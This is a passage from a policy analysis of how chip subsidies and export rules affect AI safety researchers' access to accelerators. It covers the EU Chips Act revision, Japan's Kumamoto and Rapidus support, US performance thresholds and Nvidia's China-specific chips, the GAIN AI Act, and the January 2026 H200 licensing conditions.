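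The threshold for declaring a crisis is also high. In autumn 2025, Chinese export controls interrupted Nexperia's chip deliveries to Europe and carmakers warned of stoppages, but the Council did not declare a crisis. A rise in the price of renting accelerators would fall far short of that threshold.

### The revision of the Act

The Chips Act was meant to help raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. Alliancy's *Le Chips Act 2.0 veut relancer une ambition européenne* reports that the share rose from 8.9% in 2021 to 10.5% in 2025, and that the EU's auditors projected 11.7% for 2030. An Austrian official told the news agency APA that the 20% target was no longer being pursued, according to News.at's *Österreich könnte von geplantem "Chips Act 2.0" stärker profitieren*.

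In June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement for the 2023 rules, which apply until a new law takes effect. According to European Parliament Research's *Chips act 2.0* (2026), the proposal is meant to correct an excessive focus on very large factories and give more weight to design, packaging, materials and demand. OTS's *Regionen fordern Zwölf-Monats-Frist und eigenes Halbleiterbudget für Chips Act 2.0* (2026) reports that Parliament and the national governments aim to agree on a text by the second quarter of 2027.

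The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would loosen the first-of-a-kind test. The current test requires that an innovation not yet be "substantively" present, but the proposal would require only that it not yet be "sufficiently" present to ensure Europe's resilience and security of supply. A second plant with the same technology could pass if Europe still depended too heavily on imports, though the Commission would also consider the risk of overcapacity. The test would extend to materials, circuit boards and the design work that prepares a chip for manufacturing. A single status would replace the present two, and companies could hold it without receiving a subsidy.

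The proposal also gives the highest priority to a factory for AI chips and other advanced semiconductors, which would combine a leading-edge node with advanced packaging. Pilot production could begin between 2030 and 2033. Clubic reports that an advanced foundry would need €30 billion of investment, out of €120 billion of public and private money for the whole sector by 2035. Funding for the factory would be the first European subsidy aimed directly at making accelerators, although researchers would still have to buy or rent them.

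Priority orders would remain and would apply to the new factory. The list of critical sectors would still leave out research. The proposal does name data centres as a sector especially exposed to chip shortages, and the Commission could require measures for that sector such as stockpiles or a second supplier. These measures would protect data centre operators' chip supply but would not reserve computing time for researchers.

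### Japan's terms for Kumamoto and Rapidus

Japan amended a law on advanced communications technology in 2021 so that its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) could subsidise chip factories. A company must submit a production plan and, in principle, keep the factory running for at least ten years. It must also increase output when supply is tight and prevent technology leaks. If it abandons the plan, METI can withdraw approval and reclaim the subsidy.

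TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, a joint venture with Sony and the car-parts maker Denso, received up to ¥476 billion on these terms. It uses the same nodes as the Dresden plant and began volume production in December 2024, less than three years after construction started. Toyota later joined as a shareholder. In 2024, METI offered up to ¥732 billion for a second plant, whose planned output then included 6- and 7-nanometre chips. In February 2026, TSMC's chief executive told Japan's prime minister that the company now intended to make 3-nanometre chips there, which would bring the plant within the range of nodes used for current accelerators.

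Rapidus, founded in 2022 with backing from eight Japanese companies, is trying to go straight to 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM. Most of its early public money came as research funding, which METI releases in stages after reviewing progress. The controls on Rapidus therefore concern whether the technology works, rather than whether production continues, as at Kumamoto. The government has also become a shareholder, with a special share that lets it veto major decisions.

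Rapidus started its pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and showed working 2-nanometre transistors that July. This is an early step, because a processor needs tens of billions of transistors and a factory must make such processors repeatedly with few defects. The plan METI approved in November 2025 schedules volume production for the second half of fiscal 2027 (October 2027 to March 2028). Government support would total about ¥2.9 trillion by then, six times the grant for the first Kumamoto plant.

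| Plant | Public money | Nodes | Main condition | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden | €5 billion | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | Priority orders in a declared crisis | Planned by the end of 2027 |
| Kumamoto, first | Up to ¥476 billion | 28/22 and 16/12 nm | Ten years of production; more output in a shortage | Since December 2024 |
| Kumamoto, second | Up to ¥732 billion | 3 nm, under the February 2026 plan | Ten years of production; more output in a shortage | Originally planned for the end of 2027 |
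| Rapidus | About ¥2.9 trillion planned | 2 nm | Reviews of technical progress; government veto | Planned for the second half of fiscal 2027 |

### Older nodes or the cutting edge

The Dresden plant and the first Kumamoto plant are investments in proven technology for existing customers. The Nexperia dispute showed that a shortage of simple chips can threaten a car factory just as a shortage of advanced ones can. OTS reports that in December 2026 the EU's Committee of the Regions, an advisory body, urged Europe not to focus exclusively on nodes below 5 nanometres, arguing that established strengths do most to protect key industries.

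A more ambitious project in Germany failed when Intel cancelled a €30 billion plant in Magdeburg, despite the promise of €9.9 billion in aid. Subsidising a third of a factory's cost may not be enough to get it built if the company lacks customers or cash.

One reason to subsidise cutting-edge factories is that, according to the European Commission, the EU relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, including AI chips. Making more car chips will not change that. European Parliament Research expects AI-related components to make up over 70% of the semiconductor market by 2030, so a region that makes only older chips would miss most of the market. If Rapidus succeeds, it would also give accelerator designers another supplier at a time when TSMC cannot meet demand.

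Rapidus, however, has never made chips in volume, and even if it keeps to schedule, it will start 2-nanometre production about two years after TSMC did in Taiwan. It would still be slightly ahead of TSMC's 2-nanometre plant in Arizona. Designers will hesitate to move an important product to an untested factory, and Rapidus can't improve its yield quickly without their orders. Kumamoto is clearly the better use of public money for carmakers, but only the advanced plants could matter much to AI researchers, and the benefits of those plants are distant and uncertain.

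So far, neither approach has supplied safety researchers with accelerators. The first Kumamoto plant mainly serves makers of image sensors and car electronics. If the second plant makes accelerator dies, the company that designs them will decide who gets the finished chips, as in Arizona. Japan's shortage rule would not change this, since it requires more output without giving any buyer priority.

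In January 2025, Rapidus announced a plan with Preferred Networks, an AI company that designs its own processors, and Sakura Internet, a cloud provider. Rapidus would make the processors, and Sakura would rent out computers built with them. This is the most direct route from a subsidised factory to a researcher, because a Japanese university could rent the computers. However, the plan reserves no time for research and depends on Rapidus reaching volume production. For now, the accelerators that European and Japanese researchers can use at public expense are mostly in publicly funded supercomputers, such as Germany's JUPITER and Japan's ABCI, which run on imported Nvidia chips.

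## Export limits on performance and the chips designed to meet them

The accelerators in those European and Japanese supercomputers come from Nvidia, which develops them in the United States, so the US government can decide which versions Nvidia may sell abroad. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, began restricting sales of AI chips to China. BIS defines the restricted chips by measures such as operations per second, so a designer can build a chip that falls just below the limit. Nvidia has done this with at least five data-centre chips: the A800, H800, H20, L20 and L2. In the three most powerful, the A800, H800 and H20, it reduced the specifications that BIS had limited and kept most of the others.

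### Total processing performance and performance density

An accelerator spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. BIS's main measure, total processing performance (TPP), is based on how fast a chip can do this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

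MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Many accelerators handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives both the same score. If the scores differ, BIS uses the highest.

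Manufacturers' specifications already count both operations, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. Nvidia (2021) lists the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some zeros. BIS excludes the gain from sparsity, so it counts half the listed speed, and the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

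The H200 has more and faster memory but uses the same processor die, so its score is the same, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. AMD lists its MI325X at 2,614.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, for a TPP of about 20,919. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, so its TPP is 2,368.

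| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Connection to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s | 896 GB/s over seven links |

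The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. BIS counts only dies with non-planar transistors, the raised type that manufacturers use at about 16 nanometres and below. Readly (2024) gives areas of 826 square millimetres for the A100 and 814 for the H100, so their densities are about 6 and 19.

### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

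The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied its new restrictions to a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 on a forerunner of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 scored 4% above the 4,800 threshold, and NVLink, Nvidia's connection between chips, ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

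Nvidia therefore had to get below only one of the limits, and it chose the speed of the connection between chips. The A800, announced in November 2022, kept the A100's arithmetic speed and memory but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in March 2023 with the same connection speed, less than half the H100's, but kept the H100's full speed on the arithmetic that AI uses.

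A slower connection matters most when many chips train a model together, because they must exchange intermediate results at every step. Engineers can hide much of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023 it was clear that Chinese developers could train on the H800 without significant problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

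Most safety researchers would have lost even less. A model with 7 billion parameters fits on one chip, and a researcher studying it would get the same speed from an A800 as from an A100.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

In October 2023, BIS announced new limits that dropped the connection-speed test, which Nvidia had designed its chips for China to pass, as CSET notes. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more were now restricted however slow their connection, so the new limits covered the A800 and H800. BIS's reason, quoted by Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

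A limit on TPP alone would have invited another workaround. A designer could have split one powerful processor into several smaller chips, each below the limit, and connected them. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls*, a legal summary of the changes, says that BIS added performance density to prevent this. For data-centre chips, the two measures combine as follows:

| Performance density | BIS restricts the chip if its TPP is |
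|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | 4,800 or more |
| From 1.6 to just under 3.2 | 2,400 or more |
| 3.2 or more | 1,600 or more |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt unless their TPP reaches 4,800. The RTX 3090 desktop card is well below that.

Within weeks Nvidia had samples of three new chips. Each falls just within the rule's limits, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below the 2,400 limit. The L20's TPP of 1,912 is legal only because its density of 3.13 is just under 3.2. The L2 has a density of 5.2, but its TPP of 1,544 is below the lowest limit.

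The density limit also meant the H20 needed a large die. A chip with a TPP of 2,368 needs more than 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimetre die and disabled much of it, which gives the published density of 2.9.

Wccftech reports that the H20 has 41% fewer working cores than the H100, but its TPP is 85% lower. Each working core must therefore do only about a quarter as much of the arithmetic that TPP measures, so Nvidia evidently slowed the cores as well as disabling some. Nvidia kept the H100's full connection speed, which BIS no longer limited, and gave the H20 20% more memory and 19% more memory bandwidth.

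### Why the H20 runs models well and trains them slowly

A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. The H100 can read that much about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so those are their maximum speeds in tokens per second for a single user. The H20's slower processor hardly matters here, because it does the arithmetic for each token in less than half a millisecond.

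This rough calculation puts the H20 19% ahead of the H100. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, similarly judged it over 20% faster at running language models.

The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip writes many texts at once, because it can use each parameter it reads for all of them. With about 40 texts, the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity, while the H100 still has most of its own unused. But the H100 may not have enough memory for that many texts, since the model leaves only 10 gigabytes free, compared with 26 on the H20.

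Memory can make a large difference to a chip's performance. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but Nvidia reports that it was 1.9 times as fast at running the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. In that test, the H200 had enough memory to process 32 texts at once, compared with eight on the H100.

In training, however, the chip processes thousands of tokens together and does a lot of arithmetic for each parameter it reads, so the H100 can be up to 6.7 times as fast as the H20. The four training runs of *Alignment Pretraining* would take roughly seven months on eight H100s and could take almost four years on eight H20s. Even the older A100 has twice the H20's arithmetic speed.

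The H20 would therefore suit safety researchers who mainly need a model to generate text. They might collect thousands of answers from an open-weight model to measure how often it deceives users, or use one model to search for prompts that make another misbehave. The extra memory would also let an interpretability group examine a somewhat larger model on a single chip.

Other interpretability work would be slower on the H20. Researchers often run large collections of text through a model to record its internal activity, then train a second model to find patterns in the recordings. Both steps need a lot of arithmetic. A project like *THINKSAFE* would fall in between, because the H20 is well suited to having the model write its own training examples but slower at training the model on them. With models of up to 8 billion parameters, this training would probably still be practical.

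The H20's buyers were mostly large companies. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Chinese technology companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than 1.3 million H20s on order, worth over $16 billion, or about $12,000 per chip.

A limit on the performance of individual chips is less effective when a buyer can order many slow ones and connect them. In theory, 1.3 million H20s can do as much arithmetic as about 194,000 H100s. BIS has separate controls on chips for supercomputers in China, and IFP argues that Tencent very likely breached them by installing H20s in a facility it used to train a large model.

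### The 2025 halt and the 2026 ceilings

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth or connection speed, the two features that the 2023 limits had not restricted. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments.

The government reversed its policy in July, when Nvidia said that officials had assured it of licences. In August President Trump announced that the company would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. He declined to allow the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China, but in December he approved the H200. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip that American companies could sell to China.

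The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on January 15, 2026. BIS previously presumed it would deny licences for such chips. It now considers each application individually if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter makes certain promises about supply and security. The 2023 limits still determine whether a chip needs a licence.

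The bandwidth ceiling closes the gap that the H20 exposed, because a chip can no longer qualify by pairing a slower processor with ever faster memory. BIS counts the bandwidth of all the memory a processor uses, inside or outside its package, so moving memory out of the package would not get around the ceiling. Exporters must also report the chip's memory capacity and connection speed, but BIS set no ceiling on either.

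BIS appears to have set the ceilings to fit existing products. The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and the MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP ceiling and 8% below the bandwidth ceiling. The H200 is about 25% below both, so without a further condition Nvidia could have designed a faster chip for China that still qualified.

A chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The A800, H800 and H20 were all designed for China, and a new chip of that kind would not meet this condition. However, the condition appears only in the rule's summary. Under the binding text, the exporter reports how many units it has shipped to American customers and explains why any specifications have changed since launch. A company that launched a new chip in both countries might argue that it complied with the binding text.

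The binding text also caps a company's exports of a product to China at half the processing power of that product it has shipped to American customers. A chip designed only for China has no American sales, so it cannot be exported there.

A chip that also sells in the United States is more useful to American researchers if an export falls through. Their cloud provider can buy an H200 that Nvidia does not send to China and put it in the same servers as its other H200s. The H20 was harder to redirect, although Nvidia sold about $650 million worth to a customer outside China after the 2025 halt.

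### Whether export chips displace better ones

Critics of these exports argue that they take factory and packaging capacity away from better chips. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues that if supply is tight, making Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20) for China directly reduces production of Blackwell chips for the United States and its allies, because both need much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity.

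The H20's design supports this argument. It uses as much wafer area as an H100, the same CoWoS packaging and more memory, but provides only 15% of the arithmetic throughput. A Blackwell processor joins two dies of about the same size, made on the same class of process. The silicon for 1.3 million H20s could therefore have made very roughly 650,000 Blackwell processors, if Nvidia had also had the memory and packaging for them.

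The H20 also led Patel and colleagues to revise their forecast of packaging supply. They had expected CoWoS capacity to catch up with demand in the second quarter of 2024, assuming that Nvidia would lose its A800 and H800 sales. After learning of the H20, they no longer expected supply to catch up by then. Their forecast does not measure how many Blackwells or H100s Nvidia failed to make.

The argument doesn't apply to the L20 and L2 export chips, which don't use CoWoS packaging and have a cheaper type of memory that the H100 and Blackwell don't need. It also doesn't apply to chips that already exist. Keeping the H20s left in Nvidia's warehouses in 2025 out of China could not recover the capacity used to make them.

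Some H20s may also have taken little manufacturing capacity away from other chips. Chipmakers routinely sell partly faulty dies as slower products, and a die with too many defects for an H100 could still work as an H20. Nvidia has not said how many H20s came from such dies. Orders exceeded a million, so faulty dies probably supplied only a minority.

Export sales can also encourage suppliers to expand. Orders from China presumably contributed to the early part of TSMC's rapid expansion of CoWoS packaging. But new packaging plants take time to build, and while packaging remains the bottleneck, an extra Hopper chip for China probably takes the place of another accelerator.

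Accelerators displaced by exports to China would not necessarily have gone to safety researchers. If Nvidia makes new H200s for China, the main effect is fewer Blackwell chips for their buyers, who are mostly large cloud and AI companies. If it exports existing H200s, fewer remain for the older, cheaper servers that researchers tend to rent. Blocking exports of those existing chips would help researchers only if the chips then went to cloud companies that rent to small customers, and the export rules do not require Nvidia to sell to such companies.

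## The GAIN AI Act and first refusal for American buyers

In September 2025 two US senators, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. The bill would have required chipmakers to offer accelerators to American buyers before exporting them to China and certain other countries. Congress did not enact it, but it is relevant to research because its sponsors named universities among the intended beneficiaries.

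### What an exporter would have had to certify

The September text, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), begins with a nonbinding statement of Congress's views. According to the statement, demand for advanced AI chips far exceeds supply, and Americans wait many months for the latest chips while those made for countries under a US arms embargo use up production capacity. It calls for American policy to put "small businesses, startups, and universities" in the best position to use AI.

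The binding part covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. It also covered any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, or a similarly fast connection to other chips. Nvidia had designed the H20 to avoid both combinations of TPP and density, but its memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit.

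Before exporting such a chip to a country subject to the first-refusal rule, a company would have had to announce the planned sale, including the price and quantity. American buyers would then have had at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips, and the company would have had to give them priority over the foreign buyer. The company would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, that it did not expect the export to create a backlog or reduce production for Americans, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms. The Commerce Department would have had to refuse a licence to any company that did not provide this certification.

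In a shortage, the backlog condition is much stricter than first refusal. If Commerce treated H20s and Blackwells as comparable, Nvidia could offer a batch of H20s to Americans, find no buyers, and still be unable to export them because other customers were waiting for Blackwells.

### The September text and the later bills

The September text required a licence for exports to any country not on one of three lists in the export regulations, which included some American allies. First refusal applied only to exports to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo and countries that host, or intend to host, the embargoed countries' military or intelligence facilities.

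Chipmakers objected at once. Neuffer (2025), the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, told congressional leaders that the measure would extend restrictions to more than 140 new countries and to chips for gaming consoles. He warned that the normal time to make a chip might count as a backlog, and that any American could halt an export just by signalling interest in buying.

The sponsors' later bills addressed several of these complaints. Representative John Moolenaar introduced the House version on October 31, according to LegisTrack's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the Senate version on November 6. The table compares the September text with the November bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025).

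| Term | September 2025 text | November 2025 Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where exporters need a licence | Every country outside three lists | Countries of concern, including China, and companies based there or with a parent there |
| Where first refusal applies | Embargoed countries and hosts of their facilities | The same buyers as the licence |
| Chips | All chips above the thresholds | Only chips for data centres |
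| Backlog | No definition | Formal orders that the exporter cannot fill within normal delivery times |
| Competing American requests | Commerce writes procedures, which must let buyers combine small requests | No official may choose among American buyers |

The November bill was less favorable to universities than the September text. It dropped the opening statement, which contained the only mention of universities, and a planned online portal where Americans could have seen intended exports and requested the chips. Under the September text, a dozen universities that wanted eight chips each could have combined their requests. The November bill left the choice among American buyers to the exporter and barred officials from making it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) contains the same ban.

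Both later bills would have helped large cloud companies by letting a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own data centres in most countries without the usual licence, if it met security rules and kept at least half of its computing power in the United States. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, says a similar exemption in a later bill would suit Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

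### The defence bill and the Act's status in late 2026

The sponsors' best chance was the defence bill that Congress passes every year. On September 4, 2025, Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding the first-refusal requirement to the bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025).

The White House tried to stop the GAIN AI Act. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the measure. According to Mintz (2025), the administration argued that foreign buyers would face new burdens and turn to other suppliers, particularly Chinese ones.

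The Senate passed the measure anyway on October 9, in a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) called noncontroversial. The House's defence bill had no equivalent, and the negotiators who merged the two bills left the measure out. Khawam attributes the omission to lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. Trump signed the final law on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*.

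The separate Senate bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In January 2026, the Commerce Department adopted a similar certification by regulation for sales of the H200 to China.

Banks has since turned to the AI OVERWATCH Act. The version he introduced in April 2026 (U.S. Senate, *AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026) would require Commerce itself to certify to Congress that an export would not reduce the availability to Americans of chips or components such as high-bandwidth memory. The bill does not require public notice of sales or give a right of first refusal, so an American buyer could not use it to claim a particular chip.

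That bill may soon become law. Eastland reported on December 4, 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to include it in the new defence package, which Congress has yet to pass. A day earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told senators that America should "always have access to the most advanced chips first" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill to ensure this.

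### Whether chips were scarce

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act relied on three premises: chips are scarce, exports lengthen the wait for them, and priority would shorten that wait for small American buyers. Even the claim that chips were scarce was disputed in 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on an earnings call that "everything is sold out", according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Nvidia then said he meant cloud rentals, not its own chip sales. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the shortage a nonexistent problem in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He quoted the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Gregory Allen,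 also of CSIS, disagreed, telling Transformer that Nvidia had had more willing buyers than chips since 2022.

The analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the waits might just be the time it takes to make an advanced chip. Long waits alone are weak evidence of a shortage, since a customer can wait many months even if the factory has spare capacity. By 2026 there was better evidence, because TSMC could not expand its packaging capacity fast enough for customers ready to pay, and H100 rental prices had risen steeply. Kratsios's forecast therefore failed well before its two years were up, and the supporters were right about scarcity, although neither side has published a count of unfilled American orders.

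The November bill might not have covered this shortage. It counted an order as backlog only if the exporter could not deliver within normal industry times. If every buyer waits a year, that becomes the normal delivery time, and an exporter with a long queue could truthfully certify that it has no backlog.

### Whether exports lengthen the queue

Nvidia said that selling the H20 had "no impact on our ability to supply other Nvidia products". Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, replied that the chips for both markets contain the same components and come from the same factories, so Nvidia could make Blackwells instead. McGrail is right about newly made chips while packaging is scarce, but selling chips already in Nvidia's warehouses does not reduce the supply of its other products.

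After the government halted H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia took a large charge for unsold chips. This complicates the supporters' case, because Nvidia could have sold that stock to Americans if they had wanted it. Neuffer had made the same point in general terms, writing that some of the chips covered had limited demand in the United States. H20 exports hurt American buyers mostly by using capacity that could make better chips, and only the conditions on backlogs and production capacity, not a right to buy H20s, could have restored it.

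Opponents also expected the bill to hurt American chipmakers. Howell argued that paperwork would delay deliveries to American and foreign customers alike, and that lower export revenue would leave less money for research. Brookings, another think tank, objected that foreign buyers would probably offer less, knowing that an American could take the deal at the last minute. These harms would be real if chips were plentiful, but in a severe shortage, a company that can sell its entire output in the United States loses much less from lower bids by Chinese buyers.

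### Priority without money

When the Senate passed the bill, Warren said in *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that small businesses and startups should not have to wait behind "China's tech giants". But the bill also put small businesses, startups and universities in the same queue as large American technology companies.

Suppose an exporter announces a sale of 10,000 H20s at $12,000 each, roughly what Chinese companies were paying. A cloud company can afford the whole lot for $120 million, while a university group that studies deception in open-weight models has $150,000, enough to buy eight chips for a total of $96,000 and perhaps a server to put them in. Both have a right of first refusal. If the cloud company asks for all 10,000, the November bill would let the exporter fill that order and turn the university away, as long as the Chinese buyer comes last.

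The September text would have helped the group, because it let a buyer ask for a smaller quantity on otherwise identical terms. The university would have paid the bulk price for its eight chips, though that discount is useful only to a group with money to buy them.

The backlog condition might have given small buyers more leverage. Under the November bill, one overdue purchase order from a university, however small, could stop an exporter from certifying that it had no backlog. Nvidia would have had a reason to clear small orders before applying for a licence. But the order would have had to reach the company applying for the licence, and universities usually buy from server makers rather than from Nvidia. Commerce could punish a false certification, but neither version of the bill let a buyer enforce its own claim.

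Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backed the bill, told Transformer that AI companies avoided speaking about it because Nvidia "can move you to the back of the line". A university has less bargaining power than these companies. It would also have had as little as 15 business days to make a request and another 15 to take "material steps" towards the purchase. A research group that still had to apply for a grant, or put the purchase through a university tender, would probably have missed both deadlines.

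Most small groups rent computing time or use someone else's machines. They don't order chips, so first refusal gives them no priority.

Supporters can reply that these groups would benefit indirectly. The cloud company in the example will rent out its 10,000 chips, and more chips in American data centres should lower rental prices. Safety research needs only a small share of the company's chips. If all 10,000 were H200s, they could run 1,250 studies the size of *Alignment Pretraining* at once, each using eight chips for about seven months.

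But AI developers want the same chips, and a single developer could rent all 10,000 on a multiyear contract before they were switched on. Keeping chips out of China has also not been enough to bring prices down. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the accelerators approved for Chinese buyers under the new H200 policy had shipped by May 2026, and H100 rental prices still rose steeply that year. Prices might have risen further if the exports had gone ahead, so the supporters' reply could still be right, but the increase suggests that domestic demand matters more than exports.

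Tracking a large batch of chips that an exporter had to sell at home would provide better evidence. If the reply is correct, the hourly price of that chip model on short contracts should fall once the batch is in service, and by more than the price of accelerators that were never meant for China. Cloud companies should also start to offer shorter contracts and ask for less money upfront, since those terms exclude small groups even when the hourly price is affordable. The most direct test is whether universities and non-profits then rent more hours, but cloud companies would have to report usage by type of customer, which no version of the bill required.

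## The January 2026 terms for selling H200 chips to China

In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a regulation requiring some of the promises that the GAIN AI Act would have written into law. A company that wants to sell H200s to China must certify that the sale will not leave American customers with fewer chips or a longer wait. Those customers get no notice of the sale and no right to buy first, so they depend on BIS, the department's export-control agency, to check the exporter's certification.

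The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists nine items, which amount to five conditions. BIS can still refuse a licence to an exporter that supplies every certification.

| Condition | Evidence from the exporter | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| No delay to American orders | "Necessary supporting data" on supply | BIS, if it sees the order book; a delayed customer who complains |
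| No diversion of foundry capacity from American users | The same | BIS, with help from TSMC and memory makers |
| Exports to China of at most half the product's US total | Units shipped in the United States and the chip's specifications | BIS, from the exporter's sales records |
| Screening of Chinese customers | The buyer's screening procedures, remote users and physical security | BIS on paper before export; hardly anyone afterwards |
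| Testing in the United States | A certificate from an independent laboratory | The laboratory, before each shipment |

### Delays to American orders

The exporter must certify that it will not fill a Chinese order if doing so would delay any American order for its advanced chips. This protects buyers of Blackwells as well as H200s. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) points out that it also protects buyers of gaming chips, because export law counts processors made at 16/14 nanometres and below as advanced. The condition covers new orders too, so an American who orders after BIS grants the licence should still come before the Chinese buyer.

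However, the exporter may take "normal lead times" into account so, as under the November version of the GAIN AI Act, a long queue may not count as a delay. The rule also doesn't specify which supporting data the exporter must provide. IFP suggests that BIS ask for the exporter's stock, the price it is offering in China, its delivery times over the past two years and any recent enquiries from American customers.

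BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, doubts that it can. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) says BIS has no reliable way to detect a delay unless a customer complains and can link the delay to an export. A university that buys through a server maker could rarely make that link.

### Diversion of foundry capacity

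The exporter must also certify that making chips for China will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for users in the United States. The rule gives no method for deciding this, so IFP proposed one. In its test, new production for China diverts capacity if three things are true:

- The Chinese and American chips need at least one of the same manufacturing inputs.
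- At least one of those shared inputs is scarce.
- Manufacturers would otherwise have used that input for American customers.

IFP judged that new H200s would almost certainly fail this test in 2026. TSMC's 4- and 3-nanometre-class nodes share 85% to 90% of their tools, so H200s compete for capacity even with chips made on the newer node. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, uses the same high-bandwidth memory stacks as the H200. All three big memory makers had sold out for the year, and TSMC's chief executive had said demand for 3-nanometre wafers was three times the company's capacity.

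Nvidia provided the best evidence on the third point. By early March 2026 it had made about 250,000 new H200s for China, but Beijing had not approved the imports. Nvidia then reportedly moved the production capacity to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, to meet American demand.

IFP also estimated what American buyers lose. An H200 needs six memory stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for 100,000 H200s would supply 75,000 B200s. Because each B200 is much faster, those 75,000 chips would have about 1.7 times the processing performance of the 100,000 H200s. The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output.

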